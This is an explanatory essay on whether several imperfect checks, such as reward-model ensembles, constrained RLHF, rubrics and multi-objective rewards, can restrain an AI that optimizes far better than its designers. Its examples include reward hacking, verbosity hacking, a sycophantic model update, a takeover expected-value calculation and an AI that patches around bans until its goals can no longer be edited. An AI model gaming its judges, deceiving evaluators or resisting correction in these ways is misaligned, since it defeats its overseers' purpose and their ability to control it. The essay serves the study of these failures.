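# Whether several imperfect checks can hold against an AI that optimizes far better than their designers

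## What a multi-proxy defense is and what it means to optimize against one

A multi-proxy defense is a way of training an AI system, or of choosing among its outputs, that uses several imperfect measures at once because the designers cannot write down exactly what they want. For example, the designers of a public chatbot might use three AI judges to score each answer, one for helpfulness, one for accuracy and one for brevity. The helpfulness judge scores confident-sounding answers too highly, the accuracy judge misses mistakes about obscure topics, and the brevity judge scores an answer that skips half the question as highly as a concise, complete one. The designers hope that an answer exploiting one flaw will lose points elsewhere. Padding lowers the brevity score, and a confident invention usually lowers the accuracy score.

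Some people who work on AI safety regard several checks as an adequate practical defense. Others expect a capable enough system to find an answer that satisfies every check and still defeats their purpose.

The *true objective* is what the designers want, which they cannot measure directly or write down in full. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it, such as the helpfulness score. A *check* is any single proxy, judge, criterion or constraint that a behavior has to satisfy or score well on. The *policy* is the system being trained, seen as a rule that turns prompts into answers (or, for a robot, situations into actions). Many judges are *reward models*, which are models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the judges score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring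 answers more likely.

*How2Everything* (2026), a project that trained language models to write how-to instructions, provides a small example. It combined a judge's score with a reward for staying near the length of a reference text, which averaged 97 tokens (word fragments). With both in place, a model called Qwen3-4B scored 43.5 on the project's benchmark and wrote 98 tokens per answer. Without the length reward, it scored 54.4 and wrote 130 tokens. Removing the reward raised the larger Qwen3-8B's score from 48.6 to 67.0 and its answer length from 97 tokens to 149. The researchers call this verbosity hacking, and on that reading the length check kept the models from gaining points they hadn't earned. But some of the extra words may have been useful, and these figures don't distinguish padding from useful detail.

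*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy in a way that the designers would not endorse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway where a policy controlled a car on the on-ramp. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged the car into traffic, while larger ones parked it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to brake, which raised the average speed but kept the parked car from finishing its commute.

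*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking can happen without overoptimization, for example when padding raises the score but doesn't change the real quality. Not every flawed proxy leads to overoptimization, either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues paired true and proxy rewards at random in small simulated environments and saw the true reward rise and then drop in 19.3% of their experiments.

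### Combining the checks

One form of the defense is the ensemble, in which several judges score the same answer and a formula merges their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas. Write $R_i(q,a)$ for the score that judge $i$ of $k$ gives to answer $a$ on prompt $q$. Then

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(q,a), \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i(q,a),$$

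$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R_i(q,a) - R_{\text{mean}}\bigr)^2 .$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by $\lambda$, so an answer loses points when the judges disagree about it. Suppose a plain answer scores 6, 6 and 6, while a trick answer fools one judge and scores 10, 5 and 5. The trick has the higher mean (6.7 against 6), but the plain answer has the higher minimum (6 against 5) and the higher penalized mean (6 against 3.9 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues). The minimum protects the designers as long as at least one judge does not overrate the answer. But a second trick that scores 9, 9 and 9 would win under all three formulas. An error that all judges make on the same output is a *common-mode error*, and no way of combining the scores cancels it.

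Strictly speaking, the judges in an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and brevity don't form one. Taking the minimum of these scores makes sense only once the designers have put them on a common scale. Disagreement among them doesn't indicate a mistake, since a long correct answer should score high on accuracy and low on brevity.

For unlike qualities it is more natural to maximize one score while the others stay above set levels:

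$$\max_{\pi}\; v_0^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i^{\pi} \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,N .$$

Here $v_i^{\pi}$ is the average score that policy $\pi$ earns from judge $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the *threshold* for that judge. The chatbot's designers might maximize helpfulness provided that accuracy averages at least 0.9 and brevity at least 0.6. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained language models this way (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), using the standard Lagrangian version of the problem:

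$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0^{\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\,\bigl(v_i^{\pi} - \theta_i\bigr).$$

The multipliers $\mu_i$ are weights that the training process adjusts as it goes, so nobody has to guess the right values in advance. While accuracy is below its threshold, $v_i^{\pi} - \theta_i$ is negative, and the inner minimization raises $\mu_i$ at a rate set by the shortfall, which gives accuracy more weight in the policy's reward. Once accuracy exceeds the threshold, $\mu_i$ shrinks towards zero and further accuracy adds nothing to the reward.

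Moskovitz and colleagues set the thresholds at what they call proxy points, the levels beyond which a higher score goes with worse results on the true objective. Finding these points requires at least occasional measurements of that objective. They also found that the best pair of thresholds for two correlated scores differed from the points they identified by studying each score alone. A floor doesn't stop a score from drifting past its useful range while the policy pursues something else, so some of their variants hold each score exactly at its threshold.

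A policy can also exploit a check that measures only average accuracy. If the check requires an average of 0.9, a policy that is perfectly accurate nine times in ten and completely wrong the tenth time still passes.

A *rubric*, finally, is a list of weighted criteria that a judge ticks off for each answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesired one, and the judge sets $g_k = 1$ if the criterion applies to the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't:

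$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|} .$$

Say a medical rubric gives 5 for stating the correct dose, 3 for naming the main side effect and −4 for recommending a dangerous drug combination. An answer that states the right dose, omits the side effect and doesn't recommend the combination earns (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If the judge wrongly decides that the answer implies the side effect, the reward is 1. If the answer also contains a false claim that no criterion mentions, the reward is still 1. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the first error as a failure of the judge and the second as a failure of the rubric, and improving the judge fixes only the first. Every weight in their datasets was positive, so they never used the part of the formula that penalizes bad properties.

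*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes a looser variant, in which a single judge reads all the criteria and returns one overall score. The designers then don't have to tune weights, and the judge decides how to trade off the criteria.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a failure on another, which neither a minimum nor a threshold allows. Adding a check to the sum can also weaken the defense by reducing the influence of the other checks. OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted set of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. It withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down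 ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

*Optimization pressure* is how hard the process selects outputs for a high score. The simplest way to apply it involves no training at all. In best-of-$K$ selection a model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, the judges score them, and the user sees only the winner. The pressure grows with $K$. In reinforcement learning it grows with the number of training steps. To put both on one scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$:

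$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the average, over the answers $y$ that the new policy gives to prompt $x$, of the log of how much likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-$K$ the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K} .$$

To derive it, we rank the starting model's answers by score, so that a random answer's rank $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $K$ draws has density $K u^{K-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-$K$ draws gives $\log K$ from the constant factor and $-(K-1)/K$ from the power of $u$.

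Because divergence from the original model grows only logarithmically with the number of answers sampled, selection needs a great many answers to move far from that model. Best-of-4 gives 0.64 nats, best-of-64 gives 3.2 and best-of-1,000 gives 5.9. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats, and needed roughly 700 GPU-hours to generate and score them for 1,000 prompts. OpenAI calculates in a post on the mathematics of best-of-$K$ that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers.

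*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a judge that prefers 1. However large $K$ becomes, selection can at most output 1 every time, so the true divergence never passes $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the $K$ answers hardly ever include duplicates, which is a fair assumption for long free-form text but not for multiple choice.

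KL has a more serious weakness as a measure of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-$K$ for a comparable effect, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. A policy can build up a large KL through changes unrelated to the reward, and a well-aimed change can alter its behavior drastically while adding very little KL.

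Other researchers define the pressure differently. Karwowski and colleagues vary how strongly training keeps the policy close to random behavior, and count a weaker constraint as more pressure. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies the system can effectively search. That range depends on model size, training steps, the available actions and what the system can observe.

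### The gold judge

Detecting overoptimization requires measuring both the proxy and the true objective, but the true objective is expensive to measure. The standard solution, which Gao and colleagues introduced, is to use a large reward model, called the gold judge, in place of the true objective. The gold judge labels pairs of answers, and the experimenters train smaller proxy judges on those labels. They then optimize a policy against the proxies alone and score the results with the gold judge. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the policy has overoptimized.

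In the original experiments, the gold judge had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and flipped a quarter of its labels in some runs to imitate how often human raters disagree. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold judge with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues replace the single gold judge with a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They describe the panel as a stronger reference and explicitly not as the truth, although its members match human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

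The device makes cheap, repeatable experiments possible, but a gold judge is also a learned model. If it shares a blind spot with the proxies, a policy that exploits the blind spot looks fine on both curves. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their set-up, which captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Their example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

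### What "far stronger than the designers" can mean

The dispute concerns optimizers much stronger than the people who wrote the checks, and an optimizer can be stronger in at least three ways. One is that it can search more. A system that tries 60,000 answers where the designers could read ten will find rare answers that happen to fool the judges. $K$, training steps and KL measure this kind of strength, and most experiments on reward models vary it. Two of the four mechanisms that *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists behind Goodhart's law require only this kind of strength. Selecting on a noisy score partly selects for the noise, and hard selection leads to unusual outputs where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.

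A system might also understand the checks better than their designers do. It could use what it knows about language models and the people who train them to work out which claims the accuracy judge can't verify, and write its answers accordingly. It wouldn't have to find high-scoring answers by chance. Suppose the starting model would write some disastrous but high-scoring answer once in a trillion tries. Best-of-60,000 then has less than a one in ten million chance of finding it on a given prompt, but a policy that knows about the answer can write it deliberately. Writing it on every prompt would move the policy about 28 nats from the starting model, which is much further than the best-of-$K$ experiments above but within reach of reinforcement learning. Writing it on one prompt in a thousand would move the policy only 0.03 nats on average, less than best-of-2 does.

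The system's remaining advantage is that it can take actions the designers did not think of. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from the 11th century who saw a sketch of one would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. A designer in that position cannot write a criterion against the plan, and may not object to it even after seeing it. A system can have this advantage without being smarter overall, as long as it searches a part of the space of possible actions that people handle badly. For example, some of the game-playing agents of Pan and colleagues found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, where it collected reward for staying alive without firing.

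Evidence about wider search may not carry over to the other two advantages. A best-of-$K$ experiment samples answers that a starting model already tends to write, so a defense that holds at 10 nats has held against that model's rare accidents, not deliberate attacks. Gao and colleagues likewise note that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they expect that their scaling laws may break down once models can. For unforeseen actions, an experiment's result depends largely on which moves it permits. Arbital points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless the player can also go online and pay a bystander to punch the opponent.

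## The case that several checks are enough in practice

People who think several checks are an adequate defense accept that every check has flaws, but they give four arguments for relying on the checks anyway. The arguments come from different groups of researchers, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### Each objective guards against the others

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a system several separate rewards instead of adding them into one number first. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) note in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require weighing several potentially conflicting factors. Building on this, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective acts as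 a safety constraint on all the others. For example, a system that only maximizes human happiness might keep everyone in a pleasant prison, but the prison would score badly if the system also had to maximize human autonomy.

Whether this works depends on how the system combines the scores. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that if it uses a weighted sum, there may be no weights that select the best compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 on happiness and 0 on autonomy, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. With weights of $w$ on happiness and $1-w$ on autonomy, the extreme policies earn $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. At least one of these is 5 or more, while the compromise always earns 4, so no weights select it.

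*Maximin* does select it, because maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest. This is the minimum rule for ensembles, applied here to different kinds of objectives. With dozens of objectives, though, nearly every action makes something slightly worse, so maximin selects doing nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas suggest in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that an agent in this position could ask a person for help. They also discuss *leximin*, by which they mean optimizing the objectives in a fixed order of priority. (In economics the word usually means comparing the worst scores first, then the second worst.) In the thresholded version, the agent brings safety up to a set level and only then maximizes performance.

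A threshold requires the designers to know the right level in advance. *Soft maximin* avoids this by passing each score through a concave function, one that flattens as the score rises, and then adding up the results. The function that did best in the experiments of Smith and colleagues was

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where zero is the value of taking no action. Gains bring diminishing returns, and losses grow exponentially. Here is how it would treat three chatbot answers:

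| Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Brevity | Linear sum | Concave sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Extreme | 12 | −2 | −1 | 9 | −5.5 |
| Fools every judge | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 7.7 |

The linear sum ranks the extreme answer above the balanced one, and the concave sum reverses the order. The extreme answer would need a helpfulness score of about 90,000 to win under the concave sum. If $1 - e^{-x}$ also applied to positive scores, no helpfulness score would be high enough, because no objective could contribute more than 1. But as with the ensemble formulas, the answer that fools every judge still wins, and so does one that scores 12, 2 and 2, even if the 12 is an error. Diminishing returns reduce the gain from an exploit, but the exploit still raises the total unless it also lowers another score.

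*Homeostatic* targets go further and penalize excess. Designers choose a set point, such as a room temperature, and the score falls as the measure moves away from it in either direction. Smith and colleagues square the deviation, so small departures lower the score slightly and large ones lower it a lot. The length reward in *How2Everything* was a similar check that kept answers near the length of a reference text. An agent gains nothing by pushing such a measure to an extreme, although it can still fake being on target.

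Smith and colleagues tested their functions in small grid-like environments. In one, an agent delivered two bottles along a corridor. Carrying both at once was faster but risked dropping and breaking one, which brought a 50-point penalty. During 5,000 rounds of learning, the agent with the concave function above averaged 5.57 points on the overall measure, against 2.55 for an agent with a thresholded safety objective. The two did about equally well after learning ended.

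The result depended on the scale of the rewards. When the researchers multiplied the safety reward by 100, the concave agent's score fell to −4.33 and the thresholded agent's to −0.21. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem as unsolved in their review, and OpenAI met a version of it with GPT-4o, when a new signal from user ratings helped weaken the main reward signal. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploitation, because the overall measure was a weighted combination of the same two rewards that the agents received, which left no flawed check to exploit.

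Other researchers have used multi-objective methods on language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that trained a model to balance three desirable properties of text summaries, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a training method meant to keep safety above a mandatory threshold while the model trades off other goals. Theoretical guarantees are harder to obtain. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, to a theorem about steering several payoffs at once into a target region. The theorem assumes that the region is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points) and that the system always finds the exact best response. Training a neural network on approximate value estimates doesn't meet these assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't apply.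 Even if it did, it would cover only the scores, not safety itself.

A reader of the review by Smith and colleagues asked whether combining several scores is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since the agent maximizes $S(V)$, where $V$ is the list of scores and $S$ is the function that combines them. The reader still saw advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and can change how the system combines them while it runs. Vamplew and colleagues add that designers can specify several reward signals independently, which reduces the risk of getting the reward wrong. But the reader has a point about exploitation, because an optimizer will search for errors in $S(V)$ just as it would in a single score. The protection therefore has to come from the shape of $S$ and the choice of checks.

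Smith and colleagues say that several objectives may reduce the effects of Goodhart's law when the measures are "somewhat uncorrelated" and no single objective can dominate. The harm from an exploit must also show up in at least one score.

### A loophole only has to cost more than the task

In debates about AI goals, someone often proposes a goal and a skeptic describes a disastrous way of achieving it. The proposer adds a constraint, the skeptic finds a way around it, and after a few rounds both conclude that constraints are hopeless. Defenders of the cost argument reply that this conclusion follows only if the AI's chance of getting away with something disastrous stays high however many constraints it faces. If each constraint makes the remaining loopholes harder to use, the exchange looks more like debugging, where each fix improves the program even though bugs remain.

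The argument is that constraints raise the capability an AI needs to defeat its designers' purpose, from $X$ without them to $Y$ with them. More capable systems are harder to build, so the first systems to exceed $X$ are more likely to fall below $Y$ than above it. Every constraint that raises $Y$ widens the range of systems that the designers can use safely.

Even a system above $Y$ may have no reason to use the loophole. It will do so only if

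$$p\,G - C > B,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the exploit works, $G$ is what the system gains if it does, $C$ is the cost (including any penalty) and $B$ is what the system gets for doing the task properly. Constraints lower $p$ and raise $C$.

Bounded goals lower $G$, sometimes drastically. A factory AI might be able to make a million paperclips honestly, or attempt a takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of producing $10^{20}$. If it values every paperclip equally, the takeover is worth $10^{14}$ paperclips in expectation, far more than the honest plan's million. If paperclips beyond the first million count for nothing, the takeover is worth only one. The thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues similarly cap what a policy can gain by fooling any one judge.

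With only a cap, the factory AI might still gather power to make sure nobody switches it off before it finishes. A one-year deadline makes slowly accumulating power less useful, although the AI could build another machine that keeps running after the deadline. A ban on causing any human death rules out much of what remains, because subduing billions of people would almost certainly kill somebody. A plan that gets past all three constraints is much harder to carry out than one that gets past any single one.

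Critics answer that tight constraints also make a system less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan a long project, and a developer who accepts such limits may lose out to one who doesn't. Defenders reply that even loose limits remove most of what an AI could gain from a takeover. A cap of a trillion paperclips doesn't hinder the factory, but it cuts that gain by dozens of orders of magnitude. They concede that the argument applies to the goal the system actually has, and that a badly implemented limit can fail. An AI whose deadline depends on a computer clock, for example, might tamper with the clock.

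Applying the argument to everyday reward hacking raises another problem. Doing an easy task properly usually takes less effort than faking it. As the task gets harder, $B$ falls, and when the task is impossible, a convincing fake may be the only way to score at all. Honest work therefore has the smallest advantage over faking on the hardest tasks, where people also find it hardest to check the results.

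*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes changing an AI's incentives by giving it the harmless things it wants that developers can easily provide, so that it doesn't need to subvert anyone to get them. The paper warns that an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could then concentrate entirely on that.

The cost argument holds as long as the system, using its own estimates of $p$, $G$ and $C$, expects doing the task to be its best option. But the designers have to set the constraints using their own estimates, which will be too optimistic if the system knows an easy route they never thought of, often called the nearest unblocked strategy.

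### Unlimited optimization is the wrong test

Some safety researchers object to dismissing a check because an unlimited optimizer would find any input that fools it. They say this reasoning, common in criticisms of imperfect checks, would also rule out measures that reduce real risks. No computer network is provably secure, but security engineers still protect networks by making attacks harder until most attackers fail or give up. Raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% eliminates nine out of ten remaining failures.

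Part of the objection is that Goodhart's law, in its original form, is only that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. This doesn't mean that every measure collapses completely under any amount of pressure. A large company that maximizes profit may behave badly in many ways, but it rarely has its competitors' managers killed, because governments watch for the worst ways of making money and punish them.

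The checks can also improve. Developers can build judges from the same generation of models as the policy, so it is inconsistent to assume that the policy becomes arbitrarily capable while the judges stay the same. On this view, the gap between the policy and its judges matters more than the policy's absolute strength. The objectors accept that as optimization gets stronger, the errors in the checks have to become smaller or harder to exploit. Their argument therefore supports checks that are continually repaired and offers little support for a list of criteria that is never revised.

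Legal systems use both rules and standards. Tax codes consist largely of precise rules, and well-paid advisers have long found ways around them. Criminal courts also use standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which a judge or jury applies to the whole case. A gap in the wording is less useful when an intelligent reader decides what the wording was for. A language model that judges whether an answer is honest resembles the court, and a program that counts citations resembles the tax code. The comparison is a reason to prefer intelligent judges, provided that the system they assess isn't too much smarter than they are.

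In safety documents from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe layers of protection such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, monitoring how people use it and restricting who has access. They say no single layer is reliable enough, so another should catch what one misses. Many of these layers target people who misuse a model, and they often operate after training. A filter that never feeds into the reward differs from a judge whose score the policy has trained on for thousands of steps, because training doesn't push the policy to get past the filter.

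The objection is persuasive as a criticism of hasty pessimism, but it does less to settle what happens with an optimizer far stronger than its designers. Its proponents say that nobody should expect to restrain a system much more intelligent than everything around it, and they conclude that developers must avoid creating such a gap. Their case therefore holds only if the judges keep pace with the policy and don't collude with it, and if the failures along the way are small enough to learn from.

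### Agents don't look for ways to fool themselves

The remaining argument starts from a distinction between wanting something and wanting a good evaluation of it. A mother who wants her son to work hard at school could have a son who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about whether she thinks he does. The second son gains from every mistake in her judgment. If he becomes clever enough, he will look for those mistakes, and she will need an answer to every trick he can think of. The first son has no such reason to deceive her, even if his idea of hard work differs a little from hers.

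*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* applies this to AI and calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A robust grader gives correct scores even to inputs designed to fool it. In reinforcement learning, a high score from the grader strengthens whatever processes inside the policy led to the behavior. The resulting policy need not aim for high scores. A chatbot rewarded for accurate answers might end up aiming for accuracy instead. Its grader would then only have to be right about the answers that came up in training, which is far easier than being right about every answer a superhuman system could invent.

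An obvious objection is that a chatbot with a slightly wrong idea of accuracy will still choose answers it overrates once it searches widely enough, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a shopper can choose a book worth 10 or one of several trinkets worth 1 each, and picks the item with the highest estimated value. The shopper's estimates have a typical error of 1 for the book and 4 for each trinket. With ten trinkets, the shopper picks a trinket about 13% of the time. With a thousand, it happens more than 99% of the time, because at least one trinket is almost sure to be overestimated enough to look better than the book.

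Defenders of the argument answer that a capable agent can foresee this. If the chatbot cares about accuracy and understands its own thinking, it can predict that generating billions of answers and picking the one that feels most accurate would make its answers less accurate, so it would search in some other way. It can still make mistakes, but it isn't trying to make the largest mistake possible. The defenders cite people as evidence, since someone who loves their brother has only an imperfect idea of what is good for him, yet doesn't search for a plan that seems kind but would ruin his life.

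Critics doubt that this makes the problem easier. Giving a system exactly the right values may be as unrealistic as building a perfect judge, and a system with the wrong values could compete with people for resources even if it fooled no one. Defenders respond that values don't have to be exact. Two people obsessed with diamonds may prefer different colors, but both will end up with diamonds. It is uncertain how far this tolerance extends in artificial systems, since the human example comes from brains that evolution shaped over a very long time to care about relatives.

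The argument also supports some multi-proxy defenses much less than others. It supports using imperfect judges as a source of training signals, but it counts against any design in which the AI itself aims to satisfy the judges. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls attempts to align an agent to a robust grading scheme doomed. The argument doesn't protect best-of-$K$ selection either, because that method favors the highest score whatever the model cares about. Ordinary training can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If flattering answers fool the helpfulness judge, training will make them more common, even though the policy never aimed to fool it.

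The argument holds only if training makes the system care about what the judges were meant to measure before it understands them well enough to aim at their scores. The rewards it receives until then must also be mostly right. Whether current models develop this way, or start seeking reward as they become more capable, is an empirical question.

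## The case that a strong optimizer passes every check and still goes wrong

Designers usually respond to a bad behavior by forbidding it. The opposing side of the dispute expects a strong optimizer to switch to the most similar behavior that the ban doesn't cover, and to keep doing so however many bans the designers add. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers make it more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the patching begins:

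| The AI's plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin |
| Give them cocaine | Penalties for the other drugs on the current list of prohibited substances |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | A penalty for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that administers heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
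| Pay people to administer heroin | A penalty for all involuntary drugging that produces happiness, worded to spare the better psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign for heroin | A penalty of 100 points when an AI persuades people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit its goals against its will. Then it notices an option that none of the patches covers. It could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

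Arbital concedes that the story might end without disaster if the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users, never deceived them, and always let them change its goals. But it advises against relying on that.

In symbols, let $A$ be the set of options the system can think of and carry out, $V$ the criterion by which it chooses, and $c_i(x)$ the score of option $x$ on check $i$, with threshold $\theta_i$. The system picks

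$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, A \cap P} V(x), \qquad P = \{x : c_i(x) \ge \theta_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Each new check removes options from the permitted set $P$, and each gain in capability adds options to $A$, but neither changes $V$. Suppose heroin scores 100 on $V$, cocaine 98 and jokes 5. If a check forbids heroin, the optimizer chooses cocaine, which scores highly for mostly the same reasons. $V$ would be the one score that the policy maximizes in the constrained training of Moskovitz and colleagues, or the agent's goals if it has goals of its own.

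According to Arbital, the pattern should appear only under three conditions. The system has to be searching for whatever serves its criterion. The domain has to be too rich for the designers to describe every option close to the banned one, unlike tic-tac-toe, where they can list the squares. The designers must also be unable to define exactly what they value. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win precisely, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Happiness has no such definition, and even "poisonous", a single word in English, covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary.

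In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and he was nearly as pessimistic about ad hoc proxies in general. But he expected sensible designers to notice the problem and build systems that don't maximize an explicitly defined goal. The page's author replied that once somebody worked out the details, such systems would probably turn out to maximize something over a rich set of options.

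Asking a person to approve the result doesn't necessarily help either. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes a device that brings about whatever future scores highest on its user's stated wish. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building, and blowing up the building would satisfy the wish. The device also has a button for rejecting bad outcomes, but as the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes them. This outcome scores very well too. Yudkowsky explains that such wishes sound safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling.

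### Attributes that nobody checks

A more general version of the argument appeals to Goodhart's law. Its proponents say that a proxy can look roughly right and still fail once a system optimizes it hard, as production targets did under Soviet central planning. They expect powerful AI systems to optimize very hard. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gives a reason to expect such failures: if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, which can be very bad if people care about one of them.

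In an invented example, a system divides 12 units of a resource among four attributes, each of which must get at least 0.1. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so each attribute has diminishing returns. An even split gives every attribute 3 units, for a true value of $4\ln 3 = 4.39$. If the designers check only the first three attributes, a system that maximizes the sum of those three logarithms gives them 3.97 units each and leaves 0.1 for the fourth. The true value is then $3\ln 3.97 + \ln 0.1 = 1.83$.

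The designers notice and add a check on the fourth attribute. But suppose a fifth attribute also matters and nobody has listed it. An even split among all five would be worth 4.38, but the system gives the four listed attributes 2.98 units each and the fifth 0.1, for a true value of 2.06. The new check works, but the system now neglects the fifth attribute instead of the fourth.

The damage can come after a period of improvement. In the example with four attributes, suppose the fourth starts with 6 units and the others with 2 each, for a true value of 3.87. As the system moves units to the three listed attributes, the true value rises to 4.39 at the even split, so designers who stopped watching there would have seen only improvement. The value then falls, but it doesn't drop below its starting level until the fourth attribute has slightly less than 1 unit left.

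*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that true value depends on $L$ attributes, that the proxy depends on fewer, and that both rise continuously with every attribute they depend on. A shared limit constrains all the attributes, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The paper also assumes that each attribute has a lowest possible level and that the system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

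Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state. If one were higher, the system could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

That isn't always bad, since an attribute's lowest level may be tolerable. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness. The result doesn't depend on the optimization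 algorithm.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

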